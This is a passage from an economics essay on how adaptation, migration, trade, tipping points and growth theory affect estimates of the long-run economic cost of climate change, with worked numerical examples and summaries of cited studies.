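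The standard growth model gives a way to size the loss. If capital earns 30% of output, as in DICE, long-run output is proportional to the investment rate raised to the power 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Take a country that invests 25% of its output and has to divert one percentage point of that to protection for good. Its output ends up lower by

1 − (24/25)^0.43 ≈ 1.7%

and then grows at its old rate. This is a level effect of less than a year's growth, even on the harsh assumption that the whole cost comes out of productive investment.

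The loss is larger for a poor country. If it invests 15% of its output and has to divert three percentage points of that to protection, its output would be about 9% lower, which is nearly five years of growth at 2%. That doesn't include any harm the protection fails to prevent. The cost also rises as long as the climate keeps changing, because a drain or sea wall built for 2°C of warming may need replacing at 3°C.

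## Moving capital, workers and trade to where they produce more

People and firms can also adapt by moving. Because warming is slow, investors can let buildings in harmed places wear out and build their replacements elsewhere. Sea level currently rises by about 3 millimetres a year. According to Desmet, Kopp and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Economic Cost of Coastal Flooding*, a substantial rise takes longer than buildings and infrastructure normally last, so flooding should destroy little that is still valuable. The larger loss is the location. Manhattan's buildings, for example, are valuable mainly because of the firms and people around them, and rebuilding inland would not bring back those neighbours. Land to move to is plentiful, since 90% of world output comes from 10% of the land.

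### A hot region and a cool one

Suppose two regions have equal numbers of workers and equal capital, and each produces 1 unit. As in DICE, capital earns 30% of output and labour 70%. Over 75 years, warming makes the hot region 20% less productive and leaves the cool one unchanged. If nothing moves, the hot region produces 0.8 units and world output falls by 10%.

If capital can move, investors shift it until a machine earns the same in both regions. Capital per worker in each region is then proportional to

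productivity^(1/0.7)

which is 0.73 for the hot region and 1 for the cool one. The hot region's capital has to shrink by 16%, or about 0.2% a year. If buildings and machines wear out at 5% a year, owners only have to replace slightly less than they lose, and nobody abandons a usable factory.

However, moving machines to the cool region cuts the world's loss only from 10% to 9.8%, because each machine that arrives adds less output than the ones already there. The hot region's output drops further, from 0.80 to 0.76.

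Moving workers reduces the loss much more, because people who leave the hot region escape its lower productivity. If a quarter of its workers leave and capital follows them, the world's loss falls to 7.3%. If half leave, it falls to 4.8%.

### Less saving, less capital

So far the example has kept the world's total capital fixed, but a poorer world saves less and ends up with less capital, as in DICE. *On climate change and economic growth* (Fankhauser and Tol, 2005) separates this effect from changes in the share of income people save because they expect a worse climate. In its simulations, this fall in investment could do more harm than the direct damage, especially if technological progress depended on economic decisions, while changes in the savings rate mattered less.

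The indirect losses were larger relative to the direct damage when that damage was moderate. Fankhauser and Tol therefore thought these losses were a greater concern for rich countries, which economists generally expect to suffer less direct harm.

In the two-region example, the same mechanism adds about four percentage points to the loss if nobody migrates.

| What can move | World loss, total capital fixed | World loss after saving adjusts |
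|---|---|---|
| Nothing (capital stays evenly split) | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Capital | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| Capital and a quarter of the hot region's workers | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| Capital and half of the hot region's workers | 4.8% | 6.8% |

A quarter of the hot region's workers would have to leave just to cancel the effect of lower saving. That effect varies in size between models. In Bilal and Känzig's projection, capital adjustment makes the long-run loss about a fifth larger than their direct statistical estimate.

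### Why capital markets matter so little

Krusell and Smith (2022), in *Climate change around the world*, modeled the movement of capital among about 19,000 regions. Workers can't migrate in their model, and each region is most productive at an average temperature of 11.6°C. They set the strength of the temperature effect so that total damage matches an earlier version of DICE. Without climate policy, warming peaks at about 4.4°C around 2190, and world output is then 7.3% below its trend. Because the model is calibrated to DICE, this figure is not independent evidence of the size of the loss.

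Output falls relative to trend in 57% of regions and rises in the rest, with large gains in northern Russia and Canada and large losses in India, Brazil and northern Africa. The gap between regions near the top and bottom of the income distribution widens about fivefold by 2190.

Krusell and Smith's model gave almost the same results whether capital moved freely around the world or every region relied on its own savings. The two-region example shows why. A hot region that invests a constant share of its shrinking income ends up with 27% less capital, the same drop as if investors could move money anywhere. This can happen without its owners investing abroad, because they don't replace all of their capital at home as it wears out.

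When Krusell and Smith instead kept each region's share of the world's capital fixed at its starting value, the losses from misplaced capital were large. The small gain in the two-region example therefore understates the gain from moving capital over two centuries, when productivity changes by much more than 20% in some places. A government that kept subsidizing rebuilding in declining areas would push its economy towards the fixed-share case.

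### Retreating from the coast

The estimated gains from moving are largest for coastal flooding. Desmet and colleagues divide the world into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude and simulate 200 years of rising seas. People can migrate, at costs inferred from population movements between 2000 and 2005, and firms trade and invest in local technology. The model includes no sea walls. Under moderate emissions, the median rise in sea level between 2000 and 2200 is about 1.3 metres.

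| What the model allows | Loss of world output in 2200 | Delay at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves off flooded land | 4.5% | 2.3 years |
| People move, but innovation stays as it was | 1.5% | 9 months |
| People move, and firms innovate more where they settle | 0.11% | 3 weeks |

Relocation removes two-thirds of the loss, and the growth of new centres removes nearly all the rest. In the model, firms innovate more where population is denser, so innovation rises in the inland cities that people move to. The average loss peaks at 0.47% of output in 2133 and then shrinks as the new centres mature.

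The two-thirds fall is more believable than the further fall to 0.11%, because it requires only that displaced people find work elsewhere. But it is measured against an extreme benchmark in which people on flooded land never produce anything again. The further fall depends on how strongly density encourages invention, and on new cities replacing what Shanghai or Bangkok would have become. The estimates also leave out temporary floods from storms, and the main sea-level projections omit recent findings about unstable Antarctic ice, so Desmet and colleagues expect the estimates to be too low.

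Some places suffer serious losses that the world total does not show. Vietnam loses more than 7% of its output, while inland regions gain around 1.5% by 2200. About 1.5% of the world's people have to move by then.

### Migration away from heat

Heat is harder to escape than seawater because it affects much larger areas. *The Economic Geography of Global Warming* (Cruz and Rossi-Hansberg, 2024) extends the same kind of model to temperature. In the model, warming changes how productive each place is and how pleasant it is to live in, and people respond by moving, trading, innovating and having more or fewer children. Warming in 2100 reaches 2.9°C in one scenario, close to UNEP's projection for current policies, and 5.1°C in the other.

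| Result in 2200 | 2.9°C in 2100 | 5.1°C in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of output | 1% | 5% |
| Average loss of welfare, including pleasantness | 2% | 10% |
| People living elsewhere because of warming | 132 million | 483 million |

Within the margin of error, output losses could be as high as 3% in the milder scenario and 12% in the hotter one. In the hottest regions, welfare losses over the whole future are about 4% in the milder scenario and 20% in the hotter one. Cruz and Rossi-Hansberg estimate the harm from local temperatures, so if Bilal and Känzig are right that global temperature causes most of the damage, these figures are much too low.

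To find out how much migration helps, Cruz and Rossi-Hansberg raised its cost by 25% everywhere in the hotter scenario. The welfare loss in 2200 grew by about a third. Part of that increase arises because people who stay in poor places have more children, adding as many as 5.4 billion people to the world by 2150, and the larger population burns more fossil fuel. Moving itself therefore helps less than the increase of a third suggests. But a 25% rise in cost only discourages migration, and a complete ban would do more harm.

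In another experiment, they raised the cost of migration only for people leaving Africa. With the paths of temperature and world population held fixed, both Africa and the rest of the world lose in every period. Africa becomes more crowded, which lowers wages, and northern regions receive fewer of the migrants they need to develop as they warm. But a smaller world economy also emits less, and in the first decades this benefit outweighs the losses.

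Raising the cost of innovation reduced the world's average loss from warming, though it hurt the northernmost regions. India, China and Africa grew less and attracted fewer people into the heat, so there was less economic activity for warming to damage. The smaller loss is therefore not a reason to want less innovation.

### What trade can and can't do

Higher trade costs barely changed the losses in this model. Most trade is between neighbours, and neighbours warm together, so warming hurts a country and its usual suppliers at the same time. But the model has only one type of product, so a country can't give up farming, specialize in manufacturing and import its food, which is the main way trade could help.

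*Trade to adapt* (Desmet 2025) describes a model with more than one industry, which Desmet built with Bruno Conte and others, in which trade and migration partly replace each other. If a hot country can sell goods abroad more cheaply, fewer of its people need to leave. But Desmet points out that freer trade keeps more people in less productive places, which may lower welfare worldwide. People who can't get a visa, though, are better off with cheaper trade than with neither option.

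### When storms wear out the capital

Bilal and Rossi-Hansberg (2023), in *Anticipating Climate Change Across the United States*, find that climate change makes capital wear out faster, contrary to an assumption behind the argument that capital wears out before the climate harms it. Using weather records for 3,143 US counties, they estimate that a once-in-50-years storm does damage equivalent to losing about 30% of a county's capital. Storms that strong have become about four times as likely in coastal counties over a century in which the planet warmed by 1°C. On the south-eastern Atlantic coast, each further degree raises the share of capital that wears out every year by 2 to 6 percentage points.

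Bilal and Rossi-Hansberg estimate that with warming of 4°C by 2100, American workers lose the equivalent of 2.8% of their consumption, with a range of 1.1 to 4.6%. Storm damage to capital accounts for 60% of that loss. If people can't move in response to the climate, the loss rises to 4%, so migration removes about 30% of it, with a range of 25 to 40%. In the worst-hit coastal counties of Florida and Louisiana, workers lose 5 to 9% if they can move and 25 to 50% if they can't.

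Earlier drafts of the paper found that migration made almost no difference to the national loss. Those drafts used an approximation around the economy's starting point, where a small move brings almost no gain, for the same reason that switching crops hardly helps against a 0.1°C change. The newer version uses an approximation around the economy's final state, after the climate has changed a great deal. The new method does better in the paper's accuracy checks, but the result should still be treated with some caution because it depends so heavily on the approximation.

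If workers and investors always assume that the current climate will last, migration is 41% lower by 2050, because investors keep building in places that will deteriorate and workers stay for the new jobs. Florida's workers lose a further 1% of consumption as a result, but the national total hardly changes because gains elsewhere offset those losses.

### Food pulls resources the wrong way

All these models let resources move to the places or uses where they produce most. In *Growth and adaptation to climate change in the long run*, Dietz and Lanz (2025) study a case in which resources move towards the damaged activity, because people can't replace food with other goods. If harvests per worker fall, a country that has to feed itself must put more workers into farming.

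Suppose yields fall by 10% and people eat as much as before. Farming then needs about 11% more labour and equipment. In an economy that uses 4% of its resources for farming, the rest of the economy shrinks by less than half a per cent. In one that uses 40%, farming's share rises to 44.4%, and the rest of the economy shrinks by more than 7%.

Dietz and Lanz fit a model of the world economy to data from 1960 to 2015, with separate sectors for farming, energy and everything else. In the model, research, land use and family size respond to the climate. By simulating the same period without warming, they estimate that warming drew capital, labour and research into farming, and that this greatly reduced the loss of food but made output outside farming fall by more than the direct effect of warming on it. Warming also slowed the shift of workers from farming into manufacturing and services, which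 is an important part of how poor countries grow richer.

They put the total cost between 1960 and 2020 at about 6% of consumption, which is surprisingly large compared with the 0.4 to 0.8% of output that Nath, Ramey and Klenow attribute to warming over a similar period. The estimate suggests that multiplying crop losses by farming's small share of GDP can understate the harm. It depends heavily on how much warming lowers yields before anyone adapts, and agronomists disagree widely about that.

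Dietz and Lanz's model treats the world as one place, so it can't represent farming moving from hot countries to cooler ones. They approximate such a shift using results from spatial models and find that it lowers the cost of warming only to a limited extent. In their results, farm research helps the world adapt more than this shift does.

### What keeps people and money in place

Borders are the most obvious barrier to migration. Americans can move from Louisiana to Ohio without permission, but most people in hot countries would have to leave their country to reach a cool place. Desmet and colleagues note that moving to higher ground is harder in the Netherlands than in the United States and nearly impossible on small Pacific islands.

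A city is also hard to move because a firm that leaves early loses its customers and suppliers. Many firms may therefore wait too long and then leave together. Bilal and Stock list lack of information and cash among the other obstacles, and note that government policy can make adaptation easier or harder.

Debt makes both the money problem and the waiting worse. Homeowners whose houses have lost value may not be able to repay the mortgage and buy elsewhere. A city also keeps its debts when taxpayers leave. If a city owes half a year's output and loses 30% of its people and production, its debt becomes about 71% of a year's output. The city must then raise taxes or cut services, which drives more people out. The models above leave out most of these costs, except where past migration reflects them.

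### How much of the loss moving removes

Worldwide, a reasonable guess is that moving people and capital removes between a tenth and a third of the loss from heat and storms. The upper end is based on the United States, a large country with a varied climate and no internal borders. The lower end reflects how few people are likely to move from hot countries to cool ones. Under high emissions, Cruz and Rossi-Hansberg expect warming to change where about 4.4% of the world's population lives. If that share moved in the two-region example, the loss would fall by about 9%. Moving people and capital probably removes two-thirds or more of the loss from permanent coastal flooding.

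A reduction of a tenth to a third would turn a 10% loss into one of about 7 to 9%, and shorten the delay in growth from 5.3 years to between 3.5 and 4.8. It would still leave a large gap between the estimates from DICE and from Bilal and Känzig. It would apply better to those two estimates, which do not include migration, than to comparisons between places, which partly reflect where people have already settled.

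Poor, hot countries themselves gain much less, and some lose. When investors and workers leave, a country's GDP can fall further even as its former residents prosper. The migrants may gain more than they would have lost to warming. Krusell and Smith point out that moving from India to Florida would greatly raise a person's income even without climate change. Emigration can support the wages of those who stay by reducing crowding, but lower local investment works against this. In the two-region example, output per worker in the hot region ends up 27% below its baseline once saving has adjusted, regardless of how many workers leave. That loss equals about 16 years of growth at 2%, compared with 7 years for the world as a whole if no workers move.

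## What abrupt change would add to gradual warming

Moving capital costs little only when owners can let their old buildings wear out first. If the same change in climate happens within ten years, they lose most of the buildings still standing.

### What speed does to the cost

Suppose a town's buildings last 50 years, their ages are evenly spread, and each loses value at a steady rate. Once the owners learn that the site will become unusable, they stop rebuilding. With *n* years of warning, the share of the buildings' value that they lose is

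(1 − *n*/50)²

They lose everything with no warning, 64% with 10 years of warning, 25% with 25 years, and nothing with 50 years, although the final climate is the same in every case.

Crops, cities and institutions also take time to change. Plant breeders usually need about a decade to develop a new variety, and farmers need longer to adopt it. Building codes, flood insurance and river-sharing treaties rely on records of past weather, so a fast change can make them obsolete before officials revise them. Economists often assume that each year's adjustment cost rises with the square of that year's change. On that assumption, fitting a century of change into 20 years makes the total cost five times as high.

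The main damage estimates leave out the extra cost of abrupt change. In DICE, damage depends only on the temperature. Kahn and colleagues make the harm strictly proportional to the pace of warming. By their estimate, one degree of warming costs about 5.4% of output whether it takes a century or a decade, though the loss comes sooner when the warming is faster.

A sudden loss of buildings and machines would not slow growth permanently. If abrupt change destroyed 10% of the world's capital, output would fall by 1 − 0.9^0.3, or about 3.1%, and investment would then rebuild the lost capital over a few decades. Lasting harm would have to come from places becoming less productive, or from war and failed governments, which these growth models don't include.

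### The main candidates and their clocks

A "tipping element" is a part of the climate system that can tip. The usual reference for their thresholds is *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022). The table gives the paper's central estimates, with ranges in brackets.

| Tipping element | Warming at which it tips | Time to unfold |
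|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Permafrost, sudden local thaw | 1.5°C (1–2.3) | 200 years (100–300) |
| Labrador Sea convection | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years (5–50) |
| Amazon rainforest dieback | 3.5°C (2–6) | 100 years (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8) | 50 years (15–300) |
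| Permafrost, widespread collapse | 4°C (3–6) | 50 years (10–300) |

The ice sheets have some of the lowest tipping thresholds, and the world may already have passed them, but the ice would take centuries or millennia to melt. West Antarctica holds enough vulnerable ice to raise the sea by about 3 metres. If that ice disappeared in 500 years, the fastest estimate, it would add 6 or 7 millimetres a year to the present 3. The extra rise would be about half a metre over the life of a building, which would flood many more places but leave time to plan. So the finding that people can retreat from the coast at modest cost still mostly holds if the ice sheets tip.

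Thawing permafrost (frozen ground) releases carbon dioxide and methane over decades to centuries. Amazon dieback would turn much of the forest into drier, more open land over about a century, and deforestation makes it more likely at low levels of warming.

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. It could change fast enough to catch economies unprepared. In 2024, René van Westen, Michael Kliphuis and Henk Dijkstra simulated a collapse in which parts of north-western Europe cooled by about 3°C per decade. By comparison, the planet as a whole is now warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade.

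Scientists disagree about how likely a collapse is. The IPCC judged in 2021, with medium confidence, that the circulation would not collapse before 2100. Common Dreams' *'Time for Half Measures Is Over'* (2026) reports a newer study in which the circulation weakens much sooner than earlier work predicted. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a report for the UK's actuarial profession, cites a 45% chance that key ocean currents collapse, possibly as early as 2040. That figure appears to come from research on convection around the Labrador Sea, whose collapse would cool a smaller region than a failure of the whole circulation.

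### Pricing eight tipping points

In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) made the most complete attempt to price these risks. They found 52 economic papers on tipping points, set aside the many that assumed an arbitrary loss of output, and rebuilt the more realistic models, covering eight tipping points, inside a single integrated assessment model.

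Some of the eight tipping points unfold gradually as temperature rises. Others may occur in any period, with a probability that grows with warming. The model calculates the cost of each one's effects. Thawing permafrost releases greenhouse gases that add to warming, which lowers output in each country according to Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's curve. Melting ice raises sea levels, which increases the cost of coastal flooding. The estimates come from 10,000 runs of the model under moderate emissions, with different values for the uncertain quantities.

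| Tipping point | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Methane frozen in the seabed | +13.1% |
| Permafrost | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
| Amazon dieback | +0.1% |
| Slower Atlantic circulation | −1.4% |
| Less sea ice and snow | −1.7% |
| All eight together | +24.5% |

Together, the abrupt changes raise the average social cost of carbon from $52 to $65 a tonne. The loss of ice and snow on its own lowers it, because as less is left to melt, each further degree has a weaker effect on how much sunlight the planet reflects.

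When Dietz and colleagues also varied the emissions path, the economic assumptions and the physical scenarios, the average increase in the social cost of carbon rose to 42.8%. The 95% interval runs from almost no change to an increase of 186%, and the social cost of carbon at least doubled in about 10% of runs.

Tipping points cause a small loss of income. They lower world consumption per person by about 1% at 3°C of warming and 1.4% at 6°C, and by more than 4% in some model runs. If consumption per person grows 2% a year, a 1% loss equals about six months of growth and a 4% loss about two years. The loss is much larger if warming permanently slows growth. In that case, the social cost of carbon is thousands of dollars even without tipping points, and including them raises it by another 87%.

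Some of these figures are probably too high and others too low. Seabed methane is the largest item and among the least certain, with estimates between 4% and 49% depending on how much gas escapes. The IPCC considers it very unlikely that this methane will noticeably affect warming this century. Without it, the total increase would be about 11%.

The estimates could also be too low. The Amazon estimate counts only the carbon the forest would release, about five years of current emissions, and not the loss of rainfall or wildlife. The ice-sheet modules produce less sea-level rise than the IPCC's models, and 12 of the 56 possible interactions between tipping points are missing. Dietz and colleagues replied to criticism from Steve Keen and others that the estimates were probably a lower bound.

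The method also assumes that a degree of warming does the same damage however it arrives. In the model, a tipping point does harm mostly by raising warming from 2°C to 2.3°C, and the damage from the extra 0.3°C is estimated from ordinary hot years. In *Economic implications of climate overshoot*, a review for the UK government, Dodds, Calzadilla and colleagues (2024) warn that even damages estimated from observed weather could understate the harm from some tipping points. The 1% loss is therefore a reasonable estimate of the damage from the extra warming and sea-level rise, but it hardly covers disruption.

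### Would a weaker Atlantic circulation reduce the damage?

David Anthoff, Francisco Estrada and Richard Tol found in 2016 that a slowdown of the Atlantic circulation might benefit the world economy, because it would cool northern countries that were otherwise warming. Dietz and colleagues reached the same result with different damage estimates. Every slowdown they modeled lowered the social cost of carbon, by between 0.7% and 5.7%, with the largest reduction when the circulation weakened by two-thirds.

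Both studies count little besides temperature. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo (2025), in *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake*, added the effect on ocean carbon. A weaker circulation carries less carbon into the deep ocean, so more stays in the air. They project that the oceans will absorb 4 to 12 billion tonnes less carbon by 2100, at most a little over a year of current emissions. The extra carbon in the air raises the social cost of carbon by about 1% and causes several trillion dollars of damage, roughly cancelling the gain from cooling.

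A full AMOC shutdown could go further, releasing stored ocean carbon over hundreds of years and adding 0.2°C of warming, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *AMOC collapse could turn Southern Ocean into carbon source* (2026). On top of 2.8°C, that would cost about 0.4% of output by the DICE formula, and more than 4% at Bilal and Känzig's rate of 22% per degree. The cost of an abrupt event calculated this way therefore depends on the disputed estimates of damage from gradual warming.

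The effect on food might matter most, and neither the cooling nor the carbon captures it. Trust and colleagues report that a collapse combined with 2.5°C of warming could remove more than half of the land suitable for wheat and maize. Harvests need not fall as much, since farmers can change crops and move. But if harvests per worker halved and people ate as much as before, the rest of the economy would shrink by about 4% where farming now uses 4% of resources, and by two-thirds where it uses 40%.

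The published economic gain from an AMOC collapse is small, and including one additional effect can erase it. The estimates also leave out rainfall, winds, fisheries and most of the harm to farming, so they don't show that a collapse would be good for the economy. Hansen, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2026) are re-examining the cooling benefit in *Assessing the effect of AMOC-induced temperature patterns*.

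### Weitzman and the unlikely disaster

Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the average loss might be the wrong thing to calculate. Money matters more to people who have less of it, so a disaster that leaves people with almost nothing is much worse than its percentage loss suggests. Such a disaster could therefore outweigh everything else in the calculation, even if it is very unlikely.

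The table shows the certain loss that people would accept to avoid a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster and a 99% chance of no loss. The calculation uses the common assumption in economics that well-being is proportional to −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption.

| Loss if the disaster happens | Average loss | Certain loss people would accept to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 8% |
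| 99% | 0.99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.999% | 91% |

The average loss barely changes across the last three rows, but the price of avoiding the risk rises from 8% to 91%. Weitzman showed that expected harm has no upper limit if the probability of outcomes falls slowly enough as they get worse. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. With a thin tail, such as that of a bell curve, extreme outcomes become unlikely so quickly that they add little to the expected harm.

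Weitzman thought the probability distribution of future warming had a fat tail because we can't learn enough about the climate in time. We have one planet and a short record, so we must estimate both how sensitive the climate is and how uncertain that estimate is. Accounting for uncertainty in both makes extreme warming more likely than a bell curve implies.

William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the result holds only under special conditions, namely a fat tail, strong aversion to risk, and well-being that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if the last condition were true. They accept small risks of death every day for modest gains, and societies spend only modest sums watching for asteroids.

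Robert Pindyck added in the same year that once we put any limit on how bad a disaster can be, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. The justified spending then depends on the size of the worst possible loss, which nobody knows. He also pointed out that climate change competes with other possible disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and a society cannot give up half its income to avoid each of them.

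Another objection is that governments can cut emissions faster if warming turns out worse than expected. That works less well against a threshold, because the change may be irreversible by the time anyone sees that the world has crossed it.

These objections defeat the claim that the expected loss is infinite, but not the case for insurance. Canary Media's *Economists must grapple with climate tipping points before it's too late* makes that case by comparison with buying cover against events we don't expect to happen. Dietz and colleagues' results show, on a modest scale, how a few very bad model runs can raise the average loss. When they assumed high aversion to risk, tipping points raised the average social cost of carbon by 58%, while the median increase was only 22%.

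Weitzman also proposed a damage function that stays close to earlier ones at low warming and then rises steeply:

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (*T*/20.46)² + (*T*/6.081)^6.754)

The formula gives a loss of 2.9% at 3°C, 14% at 4.4°C and 50% at 6°C. The 50% is a judgement about how bad a world 6°C hotter would be, not a measurement. But the formula is useful because it shows that someone can accept the DICE estimate for current policies and still expect severe losses in a much hotter world.

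A 1% chance of ruin is a strong reason to spend money on preventing it, but it is not a forecast of slower growth, because in 99 cases out of 100 income follows the same path as before.

### The actuaries' 50%

In 2025 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for UK actuaries, warned that the world economy could lose 50% of its output between 2070 and 2090. The number comes from its 2023 report, *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*.

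The 2023 report uses a reverse stress test, which starts from a disaster and works backwards. Insurers use such tests to find out what could bankrupt them. The report assumes that output falls to zero at 4°C, 5°C or 6°C of warming, then draws an S-shaped (logistic) curve from almost no loss today to total loss at that temperature. At 3°C, the curve gives a loss of about 30% if total loss occurs at 6°C, and about 80% if it occurs at 4°C.

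The report converts temperatures into dates by assuming warming of 0.3°C per decade, which takes the world past 2°C by 2050 and to 3°C by 2080. On that assumption, warming is between about 2.7°C and 3.3°C in 2070–2090, the period in which the report places the 50% loss.

The 50% figure follows from three choices: the temperature at which ruin occurs, the shape of the curve and the pace of warming. The report gives reasons to expect ruin at some point, including insurers' warnings that most assets would be uninsurable at 4°C, but no output data that would establish the temperature. Its assumed warming is faster than in official projections. On UNEP's path to 2.8°C in 2100, the world would not reach 2.7°C until about 2095, so even on the actuaries' curves most of the loss would come later than they say.

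The 2023 report presents the curve as a possible way to improve financial scenarios, but later wording is firmer. On the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Planetary Solvency* page, the lead author, Sandy Trust, says that the method "shows a 50% GDP contraction" unless the world changes course. This is a much stronger claim than a 50% loss against the baseline. With 2% baseline growth, that loss would still leave people in 2080 about 1.5 times as rich as in 2025.

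Trust and colleagues argue that a prudent risk manager would start with the highest estimate of loss and lower it only as evidence arrives. This makes sense for an insurer deciding how much capital to hold, because holding too much costs far less than going bankrupt. As a way of estimating growth, it is deliberately biased toward large losses, and it depends on the highest estimate being sound. The economic entry on their risk dashboard uses a 19% loss by 2050, a figure from the Kotz study, which *Nature* later retracted.

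Activists have also quoted the 2025 report as predicting 4 billion deaths at 3°C of warming. The institute says it made no such forecast. The figures come from a table that defines levels of severity, in which 3°C of warming by 2050 and 4 billion deaths are separate examples of an "extreme" impact. Armstrong McKay reached the same conclusion in climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026) after speaking to one of the report's authors.

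The actuaries' criticism of other models is better supported. Many scenarios that pension funds and banks use leave out tipping points, migration and conflict, and in some of them a very hot world produces the best investment returns. But a low estimate can be incomplete without the true loss being 50%.

### How much attention the worst cases deserve

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had neglected the possibility that climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. They proposed a research programme on four questions: whether warming could cause mass extinctions; how it could kill large numbers of people; how conflict, political instability and financial crises could spread the damage; and how to combine this evidence with evidence on other global dangers.

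They argued in part that the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate. They gave an 18% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C. They also found that the IPCC's reports had shifted towards lower temperatures over time, and that there were very few numerical estimates of extreme impacts above 3°C.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophic scenarios and that avoiding catastrophe should be a priority, but denied that the subject was neglected. They argued that the IPCC's reports and public debate already give these scenarios too much weight, especially RCP8.5, and that history shows the dangers of exaggerating how likely calamity is. Kemp and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that catastrophic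 risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

Both sides can find support in the economic literature. Many of the damage projections do use RCP8.5 or a similar extreme emissions scenario, as Burgess and colleagues say. But researchers have studied extreme consequences very little. These studies put very high temperatures into equations that describe how ordinary economies respond to ordinary hot years, and none of them models a famine that topples governments or a war over water.

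### Which findings depend on slow change

Only some of the conclusions drawn from gradual warming would hold in an abrupt change. Estimates that scale up small shocks are most at risk, because in the years with good data no region has gone through a change like the collapse of the Atlantic circulation.

Estimates of adaptation that compare hot and cool places would also be misleading. A region that warms for a century and then cools by several degrees in a few decades would have no other region's practices to copy, and its new buildings and crops would suit the wrong climate. The gains that Burke and colleagues project for northern Europe would be among the first to be lost.

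Trade and migration would also give less protection. If several major grain regions failed within a few years, exporting countries might keep their food at home. Millions of people leaving at once would meet more resistance than the same number leaving over a century.

The argument that economies return to their old growth rate is more robust. In Nath and colleagues' model, a country recovers by adopting technology from the most advanced economies, however fast the damage came. But the model gives no reason to expect recovery if a country's government, schools or trade links collapse, because the country could no longer adopt that technology.

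Abrupt change would also change policy calculations. The social cost of carbon is calculated as if each tonne does slightly more harm than the last, which suits smooth damage. Near a threshold, most tonnes do very little harm but an occasional one does an enormous amount, and nobody knows in advance which. A limit on total warming handles this better than a price based on average harm. In DICE, a 2°C limit costs so little more than the cost–benefit optimum that it would be worthwhile even if it prevented only a small chance of a large abrupt loss.

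## Whether warming reaches the sources of long-run progress

If borrowed technology keeps countries' growth rates together, warming could slow world growth permanently only by slowing the technology frontier itself.

### Ideas and the people who find them

In modern growth theory, the frontier advances because people find new ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea at once. A firm has to buy a million computers to equip a million workers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) uses this property to explain long-run growth. Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for new ones.

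In Jones's simplest model, the stock of ideas *A* grows at the rate

growth of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *R* is the number of researchers, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock of ideas grows.

If β is zero, growth is fully endogenous. A steady number of researchers produces steady growth, and a lasting cut in research effort lowers growth permanently. If β is above zero, growth is semi-endogenous, and a lasting cut in research effort slows growth only for a time. Income settles on a lower path that rises as fast as the old one. In this case, the long-run growth rate is γ times the population growth rate, where γ combines λ, β and the importance of ideas in production. Jones uses a γ of one-third.

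To compare the cases, suppose warming made all the world's researchers 10% less productive from now on, and that new ideas would otherwise have added 1% a year to income. With λ equal to 1, Jones's equation gives these losses of income:

| Years after the change | β = 0 (fully endogenous) | β = 0.2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
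| Eventually | no limit | 41% | 3.5% |

The evidence favours a β above zero. In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that if more researchers meant faster growth, rich countries' growth should have sped up as they hired more of them, but it had not. Later work by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and others found the same pattern in particular technologies. Doubling computer chip density took 18 times as much research effort by the end of a 50-year period as in the early 1970s. That implies a β of only about 0.2, because the doublings came so quickly. The estimate is about 3 for the US economy as a whole and around 6 or 7 for maize and soybeans.

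So the choice between the two theories matters a great deal after 2100 and less before. In the table, a century of less productive research lowers income by 3 to 10%. With 2% growth, income would reach a given level two to five years later.

### What lifted growth in the past

In this theory, population growth sets the long-run growth rate, but Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s to it. He attributes 0.7 points to a rising share of effort going into research, 0.5 to more schooling, 0.3 to better use of workers and capital, and 0.2 to a larger share of people in work. Workers and capital were better used partly because employers discriminated less against women and Black Americans.

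Everything on that list except population growth is a level effect. The share of life people spend at school, for example, cannot keep rising forever. These level effects still produced more than 80% of growth for half a century, so warming that damaged schools or institutions could slow growth for decades without changing the long-run rate.

Jones also expects frontier growth to slow as these gains run out. If population grew 1% a year and frontier growth fell to one-third of that rate, about 0.33% a year, a 10% loss of income would amount to a delay of 32 years instead of five. The slowdown could be prevented if talented people in China, India and elsewhere who never had the chance to do research get it, or if artificial intelligence does research in place of people. Using artificial intelligence this way would also make the effect of heat on human researchers less important.

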